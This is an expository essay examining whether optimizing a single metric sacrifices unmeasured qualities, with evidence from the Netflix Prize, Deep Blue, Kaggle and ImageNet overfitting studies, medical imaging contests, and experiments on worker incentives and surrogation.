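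The two models needed work before Netflix could use them. The contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the models could not adapt as customers added new ratings. Both problems fit the shortcut rule well, because a working recommendation service has to handle all its data and keep up with its customers, and the contestants didn't supply these abilities, which the contest didn't score. Netflix's engineers could solve both problems.

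Chollet writes that Netflix never used the winning system because it was "way too complex and compute intensive". Netflix itself said that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of bringing the new methods into production, and that by then its focus had shifted away from predicting ratings. As it became a streaming service, Netflix could track what people played, searched for and abandoned, so it relied less on star ratings.

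The first part is consistent with Chollet's point about complexity, though engineering effort means staff time, not necessarily computing power, and Netflix doesn't mention the cost of running the ensemble. The second part is a rival explanation, since a change in the business might have left the prize-winning system unused even if it had been small, fast and simple.

The events of 2007 help to distinguish the two explanations. Netflix had the code for all 107 results that year but chose to use two of them. The other 105 would have lowered the error by about another 0.009. Amatriain doesn't explain that choice, but the move to streaming can hardly have been the main reason, because Netflix was still overwhelmingly a DVD company. Most likely, an ensemble of that size already took more work than the improvement justified, which favors Chollet's reading. Streaming then made the much larger ensemble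 of 2009 even less attractive.

Chollet also writes that the winners sacrificed "inference cost, maintainability, explainability". (Inference cost refers to the computing resources needed to run a finished model.) This is plausible for an ensemble of hundreds of models, but the contestants did not neglect these qualities throughout. A chapter by Koren and Bell, two members of the winning team, describes a model that compared every film with every other and took about 58 minutes for each pass through the training data. They restructured it to take 14 minutes per pass and use less memory, with no loss of accuracy. Its recommendations could still be explained by reference to films the customer had already rated.

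Some qualities that the contest's single metric didn't measure still improved. One reason may be that speed helped teams compete, since a team whose models train four times faster can try more of them. That incentive disappeared at the last step, when a team combined all its models. Adding another model could then only help the score, and someone else would have to run it.

The contest also harmed customers' privacy, because Netflix published their ratings. Netflix canceled a planned second contest after researchers showed that it might be possible to identify some customers from the supposedly anonymous data. The harm would have been the same if every team had ignored RMSE.

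The prize could have been a good use of money whether or not Netflix used the final entry. Amatriain defends it because a sharply defined problem got thousands of teams to work on recommendation, and Netflix learned from them. The contest showed the value of matrix factorization at scale, of allowing for changes in taste over time, and of combining models. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh add that many researchers had been skeptical of restricted Boltzmann machines until an independent competition showed that they worked. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* repeats a remark by Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, about the cost of labor: "You're getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour." These judgments come from people with an interest in the contest's reputation, but Netflix's adoption of the two models counts in its favor. They gave Netflix most of the available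 accuracy in the first year, and they were a small part of one entry.

### Did better predictions mean better recommendations?

Netflix wanted to recommend films that people would enjoy. It chose to measure the error in predicted ratings, which Amatriain calls a "proxy question", because that was easier to evaluate. But customers see a short list of suggestions, and only the order of the films matters for that list.

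| | Film A | Film B | Film C | RMSE | First suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | | |
| System 1 predicts | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.78 | Film B |
| System 2 predicts | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | Film A |

System 1 would win a contest scored on RMSE. System 2 predicts every rating one star too low, but it ranks the films correctly, so it recommends the best one first.

*Recommender Systems* (2012), a survey of the field, compared two very simple methods on Netflix ratings. One predicts that a customer will give every film that customer's own average rating, and the other predicts each film's average rating. The first had the lower error, but it is useless for making suggestions because it gives every film the same score. (On the contest's own data, Feuerverger and colleagues report a slightly lower error for the second method, 1.0528 against 1.0688.) The second method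 does rank films, although its top choices were films with fewer than five ratings, all of them perfect. The survey concludes that methods can differ much more for users than their error scores suggest.

The most direct test is *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (2010), by Paolo Cremonesi, Roberto Turrin and Yehuda Koren, who was on the winning team. They measured how well various algorithms picked a few items that a user would like. Improvements in RMSE often did not improve these picks. A method that gave everyone the same suggestions beat some common personalized algorithms and came close to sophisticated ones. Two simple algorithms did best, regardless of their RMSE.

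The study acknowledges that a handful of very popular items can distort its results. Popular films collect more ratings, so they are more likely to turn up among the test items, and a method that always suggests them looks better than it is. Someone who has already heard of a film may get little from the suggestion. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the last few hundredths of RMSE helped Netflix's customers, but it doesn't show that those gains were worthless. Showing that would have required an experiment in which some customers got suggestions from the two-model blend and others from the full ensemble.

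The link between accurate predicted ratings and good suggestions was weak from the start of the Netflix Prize. The contest did not break that link, so this was not an example of Goodhart's law. A lower RMSE still meant more accurate predictions in 2009, as it had in 2006.

Netflix kept predicted ratings as one ingredient among several. Amatriain gives a basic version of the later approach, in which a film's score for a customer is

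score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The system learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from past behavior, and b is a constant. Netflix also added other signals. Engadget's *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations* highlighted a company graph in which ratings and other refinements together improved rankings by more than 200% over the baseline. It is unclear how much of that came from the ratings. In 2017, as Netflix announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, it replaced the star ratings that contestants had spent three years learning to predict with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

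Academic researchers were slower to move on from rating error. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the subject, reports that they judged systems by it for almost two decades before treating recommendation as a ranking problem. The prize covered only part of that period, but it made the metric famous. In 2012, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation* that the general consensus was that rating error alone was far from enough, but that it was still by far the dominant way to evaluate systems on past data.

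### Newell's case for chess

In Chollet's account, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell worried in the 1970s that AI was making no real progress toward a theory of cognition, so he proposed chess as a new grand goal for the field. Newell's 1973 paper, "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win", is mainly about experimental psychology. In it, he complained that psychologists kept discovering separate phenomena and asking either-or questions about them, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once, and that the answers never added up to a theory of the mind.

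One remedy Newell suggested was to take a single complex task and explain all of it. Chess was a good candidate because it involves reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning, including study from books. A theory that explained everything a chess player does would have to explain much of human thought.

This is a sensible argument about people, but it doesn't imply that a machine that wins at chess must think like a person. Newell's proposal didn't depend on that idea, though he had helped to spread it. In 1958 he, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

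Playing chess well does not prove that a machine has the perception, memory and planning that people need to play well. The argument that it does depends on there being only one way to play well, and machines can do a task differently from people. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division without any of the concentration that a person needs.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Chollet describes the "A-star algorithm" as the heart of the machine, but its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, write in their 2002 paper "Deep Blue" that it used a form of alpha-beta search.

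The two methods solve different problems. A-star finds the shortest route to a destination, for example on a road map. It always extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Chess differs from route-finding because an opponent chooses every second move and tries to beat the program.

Alpha-beta search assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for itself, and it skips moves that cannot change the decision. Suppose the program has calculated that if it plays move A, the opponent's best reply leaves the program one pawn ahead. It then examines move B and finds that the first reply leaves it two pawns behind. It can reject B without checking the opponent's other replies, because the opponent will choose that reply or one that is even worse for the program. Over millions of positions, these savings let the program search several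 moves further ahead.

Deep Blue ran this search on 480 chips built specially for chess and typically examined between 100 million and 200 million positions per second. It evaluated a position by adding up values for around 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It also had a library of openings and a database of solved endgames.

Chollet's mistake about the algorithm doesn't affect the argument. Neither alpha-beta search nor A-star is a model of human thought, since no person examines 100 million positions a second. The general method works for other two-player games, but the chips and the 8,000 features were useful only for chess. This was a shortcut in Chollet's sense because the designers reached the target without building anything like the mental abilities Newell had listed.

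Researchers did learn from the match that the 1958 inference about cognition was wrong, since fast search and a carefully tuned scoring function were enough to beat the best human player. That negative result was useful, but they learned almost nothing about how Kasparov played.

Research on human players taught psychologists more. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master could correctly place about sixteen pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage nearly disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces and don't simply have better memories. Newell had this kind of study in mind, and it didn't require a strong chess program.

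It is therefore hard to say what the engineers gave up. IBM's team wanted to beat the world champion and did, so it falls under Chollet's 2019 exception for people who only want the task done. The rule applies only if the goal belonged to AI research in general and was to understand intelligence. Even then, the loss was at most some progress in the theory of cognition, and only if chess programming drew away people and money that would otherwise have gone into studying the mind. Some of Deep Blue's designers were computer hardware specialists, who seem unlikely to have taken up psychology instead.

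### What the two cases leave open

The Netflix Prize shows that the effect is real and how it happens. The rules scored one number, blending always improved it, and someone other than the contestants would have had to run the blend. Readers can trace each step in the documents, which a statistical correlation would not allow. The case also matches the condition in the formal models that nobody protects the quality the metric omits.

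These two cases don't show how often the rule holds. Chollet chose them because they illustrate it, and they are famous partly because they make good stories. If the rule held in only one project out of twenty, someone who knew of two hundred projects could still find ten examples. Estimating how often it holds requires a set of projects that nobody picked for their outcome, such as those in the complete records of a contest website like Kaggle.

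We also cannot rerun either case with a different metric. Netflix could have required every entry to produce its predictions on one ordinary computer within an hour. The winner might then have been a fast system that scored 0.87, or the teams might have found a way to reach 0.8567 with ten models.

Chess has come closer to a second trial, though with the same metric, winning games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The same algorithm mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs of the time. So a more general way to win at chess existed, and people found it while still trying to win games. But they also had twenty years of hardware improvements and new methods for training neural networks, so the comparison can't show what IBM would have built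 in 1997 with a different target.

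## Records from many machine learning competitions and benchmarks

Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine learning contests since 2010, publishes records of thousands of them. The records show fairly clearly whether high scores hold up on new data, but contain much less about what the winning models cost to run or whether anyone used them.

### How a Kaggle contest works

The company or university behind a contest supplies the data and chooses the metric. Contestants get a training set, which includes the correct answers, and a test set, which doesn't. In the standard format, they submit predictions for the whole test set, usually many times. Kaggle has already split the test set at random into public and private parts, without telling contestants which examples are in which. It scores each submission on both parts but shows only the public score, on a leaderboard. When the contest ends,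 Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the final ranking.

The private part of the test set guards against overfitting to the public part, as the secret test set did in the Netflix Prize. If the leading models typically score 92% on the public part and 90% on the private part, the public leaderboard has overstated the contestants' progress by two points.

### Public and private scores in 120 contests

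Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests that involved sorting examples into categories and had at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that used accuracy as the metric.

The researchers first compared public and private scores across all submissions to each contest. If contestants were mostly exploiting luck, public scores would keep rising while private scores leveled off. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two rose together by nearly the same amount. The researchers then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting would be most serious. These scores matched a little less closely, but in the four contests with the most submissions, the gap was at most about one point.

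The strictest comparison was with how often a random split of the same test set would produce a gap as large as each submission's real one. In three of the four biggest contests, large gaps were more common than chance would explain, especially among the top 10%, so contestants probably did overfit, but only slightly.

A contest run by the insurer Allstate shows how both findings can be true, because the top submissions' drop in score was small but unlikely to be luck. Contestants made 24,532 submissions, and the best were right about 55% of the time. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples, chance alone would typically separate a model's two scores by about 0.24 percentage points. The top submissions scored about one point lower on the private examples, roughly four times that amount, which still left them right about 54% of the time.

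Five contests had much larger average gaps, and each had an obvious flaw. In one, about robots detecting surfaces, the public and private parts weren't random samples of the same data. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. The other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on a test of 100 examples will typically differ from its true accuracy by three points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

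The evidence is weaker for the 86 contests with other metrics because Kaggle's data didn't allow the same calculation of chance, but the overall pattern looked similar.

### When the private data are different

In *Kaggle Chronicles*, a later study of more contests over more years, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) measured the average gap between each participant's public and private scores, as a percentage of the range of public scores in that contest. Apart from a few extreme cases, the gap was about 5–10%. In a contest with public scores from 50% to 90%, that would be two to four percentage points.

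This result looks worse than the earlier one, but the two use different measures. Bönisch and Losaria counted gaps in both directions, so ordinary noise adds to their average instead of canceling out. One very poor submission can also widen the range and make every gap look smaller.

The most interesting cases are contests in which the private data came from a later period. In one, the trading firm Optiver asked entrants to predict the closing prices of Nasdaq stocks. After the deadline, the organizers ran the submitted models on new market data. Public scores had become nearly perfect, but private scores had improved only slightly.

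In the M5 forecasting contest, teams predicted 28 days of sales at Walmart. Sales had risen every June for several years, so many teams multiplied their forecasts by a number between 1.02 and 1.05, which improved their public scores. Sales did not rise as expected in June 2016, and the multiplied forecasts were too high. Some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, and some that had not used a multiplier rose 1,000 to 5,000 places. The multiplier is a shortcut in Chollet's sense because it improved scores without any better understanding of what makes sales rise.

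A random split would probably not have exposed it. If the public and private examples had both come from the earlier months, the multiplier would have helped on both. The close match between public and private scores in most contests therefore shows only that the models work on more data of the same kind.

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook ran on Kaggle in 2019 and 2020, had a similar result without any change of season. Contestants had to identify videos in which software had altered a person's face or voice. Facebook announced in 2020 that the best model on the public data scored about 83%. On a hidden set that included videos from other sources, the best score was about 65%, from a model that had ranked fourth on the public data.

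### New photographs for an old benchmark

Researchers reuse some benchmarks for far longer than any contest lasts. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, computer vision researchers judged new models by their accuracy on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They had no private test set for a final check, so they could easily have overfit to those photographs.

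Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and followed the original procedure for checking the labels. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Accuracy on old photographs | Accuracy on new photographs | Old rank | New rank |
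|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old photographs scored about 11 points higher on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues point out that this result doesn't exclude every kind of overfitting, because reuse might have inflated all the scores by the same amount.

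The new photographs were probably harder. The researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by asking online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. They used the share of workers who picked a photograph to measure how easy it was to recognize. But only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measurements were noisy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed how this noise could make the new test harder. Most of the candidate photographs were harder to recognize than ImageNet's. A candidate picked by eight out of ten workers was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same result to be a hard photograph that had scored well by chance. When they asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average share who picked it was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new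 one. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5. This effect is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a noisy measurement also selects for noise.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that so much reuse did so little damage partly because the models are alike. Two models that are each right on 75% of photographs and make their mistakes independently would both be right on about 56% and both wrong on about 6%, or 62% in total. Across 66 ImageNet models, the average pair was both right or both wrong on 85%.

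Picking the highest scorer produces a smaller false gain when the models make similar mistakes. If a test happens to contain easy photographs, nearly every model scores higher, and picking the best one adds little to that increase. In the earlier example of 200 equally good image classifiers, the best one appeared to gain 2.6 points by chance. That calculation assumed independent mistakes, so for any two models, one would be right and the other wrong on 18% of images. If they differed on only 5%, the false gain would shrink to about 1.4 points.

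A large test set also helps. Mania and colleagues calculate that, without relying on similarity between models, researchers could score 257,397 models on 50,000 photographs and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the truth. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples the number of models. Both figures assume that nobody uses earlier scores to design later models, but researchers routinely do, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

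These reassuring results may not extend to rankings of language models. Many benchmark questions are on the web and can end up in a model's training data, and companies can choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. New votes on the chosen variant would remove that advantage, as Kaggle's private test set does.

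### Do gains on ImageNet help elsewhere?

The shortcut rule is about qualities that nobody scored, so the lack of overfitting doesn't refute it. The contest records support only the first of Chollet's three claims, that the metric improves. They don't measure, for example, how well a model works on other kinds of images.

Engineers who need a network to recognize something such as plant diseases usually adapt one that someone else trained on ImageNet, which is called transfer learning. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested this with 16 networks on 12 other image collections, including food, cars, flowers and pets. When they kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other collections was 0.99. When they continued to train the whole network,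 it was 0.96. Accuracy on the other collections, which the ImageNet benchmark does not score, therefore rose almost in step with ImageNet accuracy.

They also found an exception that fits the shortcut rule unusually well. At first they used published networks that other researchers had trained, and the correlation nearly disappeared when they kept those networks fixed. The cause was a few training settings, such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from being too certain of its answers. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, mostly for the better, but reduced accuracy on the other collections by about as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst.

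Someone who compared settings by ImageNet accuracy alone would have turned these on and had no reason to suspect a problem. The network's design was otherwise the same, so the settings clearly caused the damage, which is much harder to show in a case like the Netflix Prize. But the damage was much smaller when engineers went on to train the whole network for the new task, which usually gives better results anyway.

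All 12 of those collections came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the exercise with images that people had gathered for a practical purpose, adapting 19 models to six tasks. For the models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the table shows how much each task's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose for every 10 points of ImageNet accuracy.

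| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying wild animals from automatic cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

The satellite task doesn't prove much, because nearly every model was already right at least 98.5% of the time. The eye disease task had plenty of room for improvement, and Fang and colleagues raised scores by at least 3 points on the same scale by changing how they trained the models, for example with more data, larger images and more varied coloring. The winners of the Kaggle contest on the same task scored even higher. Switching to a newer network made almost no difference.

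None of the six tasks shows a clear decline as ImageNet accuracy rises. Most merely failed to improve, which is one reading of "at the expense of". The eye disease models arguably ended up worse than they could have been, since the years of work on ImageNet could have gone into better training methods for medical images. But nobody knows whether the same researchers would have done that work, and Fang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the field has over-optimized for ImageNet.

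### Medical imaging contests

Medicine is a good place to look for qualities that metrics omit, because a doctor needs much more from a program than a high average score. Its records are also unusually complete. In *Why is the winner the best?*, Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023) surveyed the people involved in all 80 competitions held at two medical imaging conferences in 2021.

In the 54 responses from organizers, the winner beat the best existing method in 43% of cases, but the organizers considered the underlying problem solved in 11%. Solving the problem is a much harder standard than beating existing methods, and falling short of it doesn't mean that anything got worse. Organizers reported substantial progress in 47% of competitions and minor progress in another 32%.

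Some of the comments are closer to what Chollet has in mind. Winners rated designing a method around the metric as one of the most important strategies. Several organizers said that their metrics failed to reflect what mattered medically. In some competitions, programs became much better at labeling individual pixels but hardly any better at judging whole cases, which usually matters more to doctors. Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that common efforts focus largely on "overfitting to the current metrics rather than solving the underlying domain problem". "Overfitting" here means something close to the shortcut rule, since the scores themselves could be accurate.

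The choice of metric can decide who wins. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 150 contests held up to 2016 and recalculated the rankings of tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline an organ or a tumor. One common metric is the largest distance between the program's outline and an expert's. A variant ignores the largest 5% of distances, so a program that draws an excellent outline plus one stray dot far away does badly on the original metric and well on the variant. In one task, the program that ranked last on the original metric ranked first on the variant.

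The rankings were also unstable because the test sets were small, with a median of 20 cases. When the researchers repeatedly drew new test sets at random from the existing cases, the winner stayed first in only 21% of the tasks, even with the most stable metric they tried.

Kaggle's medical contests are usually larger, but the winner's lead can still be too small to mean much. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compared the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10% with the typical shift between public and private scores. In six of eight contests, the lead was smaller than the noise or the overfitting. This is compatible with the results of Roelofs and colleagues, because a score can be accurate to within a point and still be useless for separating entries a tenth of a point apart. The work on those last improvements brought the organizers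 little benefit, as in the final stretch of the Netflix Prize.

One of the six was the 2017 Data Science Bowl, in which contestants had to detect lung cancer on CT scans. According to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, the competition offered $1 million in prizes and provided labeled scans from 1,397 patients. Of the 1,972 teams that took part, 394 completed every phase.

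Other researchers later tested the top three entries on 300 scans, half of them from a source outside the contest, and showed the same scans to 11 radiologists (Jacobs and colleagues, *Deep Learning for Lung Cancer Detection on Screening CT Scans*, 2021). They measured how often a program or radiologist would rate a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The radiologists averaged 0.917. The first-place entry scored 0.877, the second 0.902 and the third 0.900, and only the first was clearly worse than the radiologists. The contest had therefore produced programs that did this task nearly as well as radiologists, even when half the scans came from elsewhere, but it hadn't reliably identified the best program.

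Many medical programs do worse. *Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Lung Disease Detection*, a review, reports that models trained at a single hospital consistently lose accuracy when they are used in another setting. The reported drop is several points on a measure like the one Jacobs and colleagues used.

Contests may also draw attention away from other diseases. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found that lung cancer's share of AI papers on medical imaging jumped after 2016, while its share of the general cancer literature stayed about the same. They suspect the Kaggle lung contests contributed. But breast cancer's share of the AI papers didn't fall noticeably.

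Ordinary research papers have weaker safeguards than contests, since their authors usually run the tests themselves. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, more than 80% of which claimed to beat earlier methods. In the image classification papers, the median improvement in accuracy was one point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical new method got five more images right than its rival. The researchers estimated that 86% of these classification papers had more than a 5% chance of being wrong about which method was better, and 58% had more than a 30% chance. To support a one-point improvement, a test set would need to be at least eight times as large.

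### Can anyone use the winning models?

Chollet writes that companies can rarely use winning Kaggle models in production. He knows the field well, but "rarely" is an impression, because there doesn't seem to be a systematic count of how many winning models were deployed. The large studies of contests record scores, methods and organizers' opinions. A count would also need to be compared with the deployment rate of models that companies build for themselves, many of which never reach production either.

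The next best evidence is the size of the models, since a large ensemble takes more computation to run and more work to maintain. Bönisch and Losaria used a language model to list the techniques in 4,419 descriptions of contest solutions, most of them from top teams. Ensembles were among the most common techniques, but so were EfficientNet and LightGBM, two kinds of model designed to save computation. A description may mention a technique that wasn't part of the final entry, and the list doesn't show how large the ensembles were.

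Half of the survey respondents in the 2021 medical competitions submitted a single model. Those who combined several used a median of five, compared with hundreds in the Netflix Prize. Running five models takes roughly five times as much computation as running one, which may or may not matter to a hospital that processes a few hundred scans a day. But winners used ensembles more often than other participants, so competitive pressure probably pushes entries toward greater complexity.

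Competing on one metric doesn't always produce slow or complicated programs. In one competition, the winning program was about as accurate as the best existing method but ran 19 times faster and used 60% less memory. Several organizers also said that simple methods continued to beat complicated ones. In the Kaggle contest on locating proteins, the first-place solution relied on a single standard network, according to Fang and colleagues.

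Organizers don't have to use all of a winning ensemble. Fang and colleagues report scores for both the ensemble and its parts in two Kaggle contests.

| Contest | Best single model in the winning entry | Whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava leaf disease (accuracy) | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| Diabetic eye disease (agreement with doctors, where 1 is perfect) | 0.927 | 0.936 |

In the cassava contest, researchers at Makerere University in Uganda wanted to help farmers diagnose diseased plants from photographs taken with cheap cameras. An ensemble of several large networks would be awkward to run on an inexpensive phone. But one of the winner's models was a MobileNet, a type of network designed for phones, and it scored 89.4% alone. An app using only this model would misdiagnose about 106 leaves per thousand, compared with 87 for the full ensemble.

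## Experiments that raise the pressure on a metric

Kaggle's records can't show what the same contestants would have built without a leaderboard, but experiments can answer that kind of question. Researchers choose the metric and how much pressure to put on it, and they separately measure a quality the metric leaves out. If that quality falls only under pressure, the metric is very likely the cause. The drawback is that the tasks are usually simple and the experiments short.

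### Paying factory workers for speed

Economists have tested the theory of competing efforts by paying people for quantity and then checking quality. A good test requires workers to believe that nobody is checking quality closely. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) found these conditions at five factories in Fujian, China, where workers packed clocks and alarm devices or fitted parts into clock modules. Managers counted each person's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and recorded who had made it.

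The experiment covered 126 workers in nine sessions, most of which lasted three days. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was typically about 24% above average output. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the halves swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker's output with and without the bonus. The bonuses averaged about 40% of base pay.

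Workers produced 16% more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone, and their defect rate rose by 72%. Defects were rare, so the absolute increase was small. In rounds without the bonus, workers made 1.2% of the mistakes they could have made, compared with 1.6% in rounds with it, a difference in averages that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The 72% comes from a calculation with logarithms that compares each worker with their own record. Zero has no logarithm, and about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers added a tiny amount to every record. They report that the size of this amount didn't matter, but percentages calculated this way can be unreliable, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

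The factories still got more good products. Suppose each product can have only one defect. In the time a worker without the bonus makes 100 products, of which 1.2 are faulty, a worker with the bonus makes 116, of which about 1.9 are faulty. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory loses money only if a faulty product costs it more than about twenty times what a good one earns. That is unlikely for a wall clock but quite possible for a car's brakes.

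The encouraging letter raised output by about 9% over the baseline, with no significant rise in defects when the researchers compared each worker with their own earlier record. So the workers could go somewhat faster without becoming careless. Like the team with ten hours a week, they seem to have used up slack first, in response to the letter, and given up quality only for the bonus.

The results also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers.

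| Usual pay | Change in output with the bonus | Change in defect rate with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate (pay per unit) | +3.7% | No significant change |

In the version published in 2018, the effect on quality is again significant only for workers on a flat wage. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their top speed, so an extra bonus changed little. Piece rates may still have lowered the quality of their work long before the experiment, since in the theory people who earn more per unit take less care. The factories had also chosen their own pay systems, so the two groups might have differed in other ways.

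### When quality holds up

Many similar experiments found little or no loss of quality. Tanjim Hossain and John List, who both worked on the Fujian study, had earlier paid bonuses for quantity in one of the same factories. In that experiment, the managers could see the quality of the work, and it did not fall.

The same difference appeared within a single task when the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports before a deadline. The reports arrived much sooner. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, stayed just as good, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. People may maintain quality without being rewarded for it if someone can see who did the work.

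Making workers pay for their mistakes can also help. In a study of a company that installed car windshields, workers on piece rates had to replace any windshield they installed badly at their own cost. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion that workers should own the machines they use.

Two experiments with teachers bear on the dispute over test scores that opened Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper. In India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman studied teacher bonuses for higher math and language scores in 300 rural schools, some of which they had randomly assigned to receive no bonus. After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in math and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead in science and social studies, which did not count toward the bonus, probably because better reading and arithmetic help with other subjects. In Kenya,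 Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that a similar program raised scores on the exams that counted toward the bonus but left scores on other exams unchanged.

These results fit the economic theory better than they fit a general shortcut rule. Rewarding one measure harmed an unrewarded quality in Fujian, left one unchanged in Kenya and improved others in India, depending on whether the tasks competed.

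The form of the reward also affects how many people cheat. In a laboratory experiment, *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared three ways of paying people to make words from scrambled letters: a fixed amount per word, a bonus for reaching a target, and a prize for beating the others. Participants produced about the same number of correct words under each scheme, but more of them overstated their results when pay depended on a target. Someone one word short of a target can gain the whole bonus by claiming one extra word, while under payment per word the same lie earns only the pay for that word. This is gaming and not merely neglect, because participants misreported their results.

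### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Experiments on pay don't cover Chollet's central case, an engineer who works alone and so has no employer to deceive. Research on *surrogation*, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it represents, comes closer. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may start to think of the survey score as satisfaction itself, and then choose a project that raises the score over one that would please customers more.

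Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, predicted that surrogation would be more common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported this. Ridgway had argued in 1956 that using several measures would not solve the problems of using one. The experiments suggest that it at least reduces surrogation, perhaps because a survey score is harder to mistake for satisfaction when it is reported alongside the number of returning customers. But both numbers measure satisfaction, and adding more such measures would not protect a quality that none of them covers, such as running cost.

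Choi and colleagues favor the explanation that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. If so, the effect doesn't require a financial incentive. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure produced the effect, even when the measure had no influence on pay. That condition is much closer to the situation of an engineer who checks the same accuracy score forty times a day.

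*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who helped select the strategy were less likely to lose sight of it. Engineers who set their own goals may get some of the same protection. Another experiment, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), found that flexible measurement systems helped when business conditions were changing quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another.

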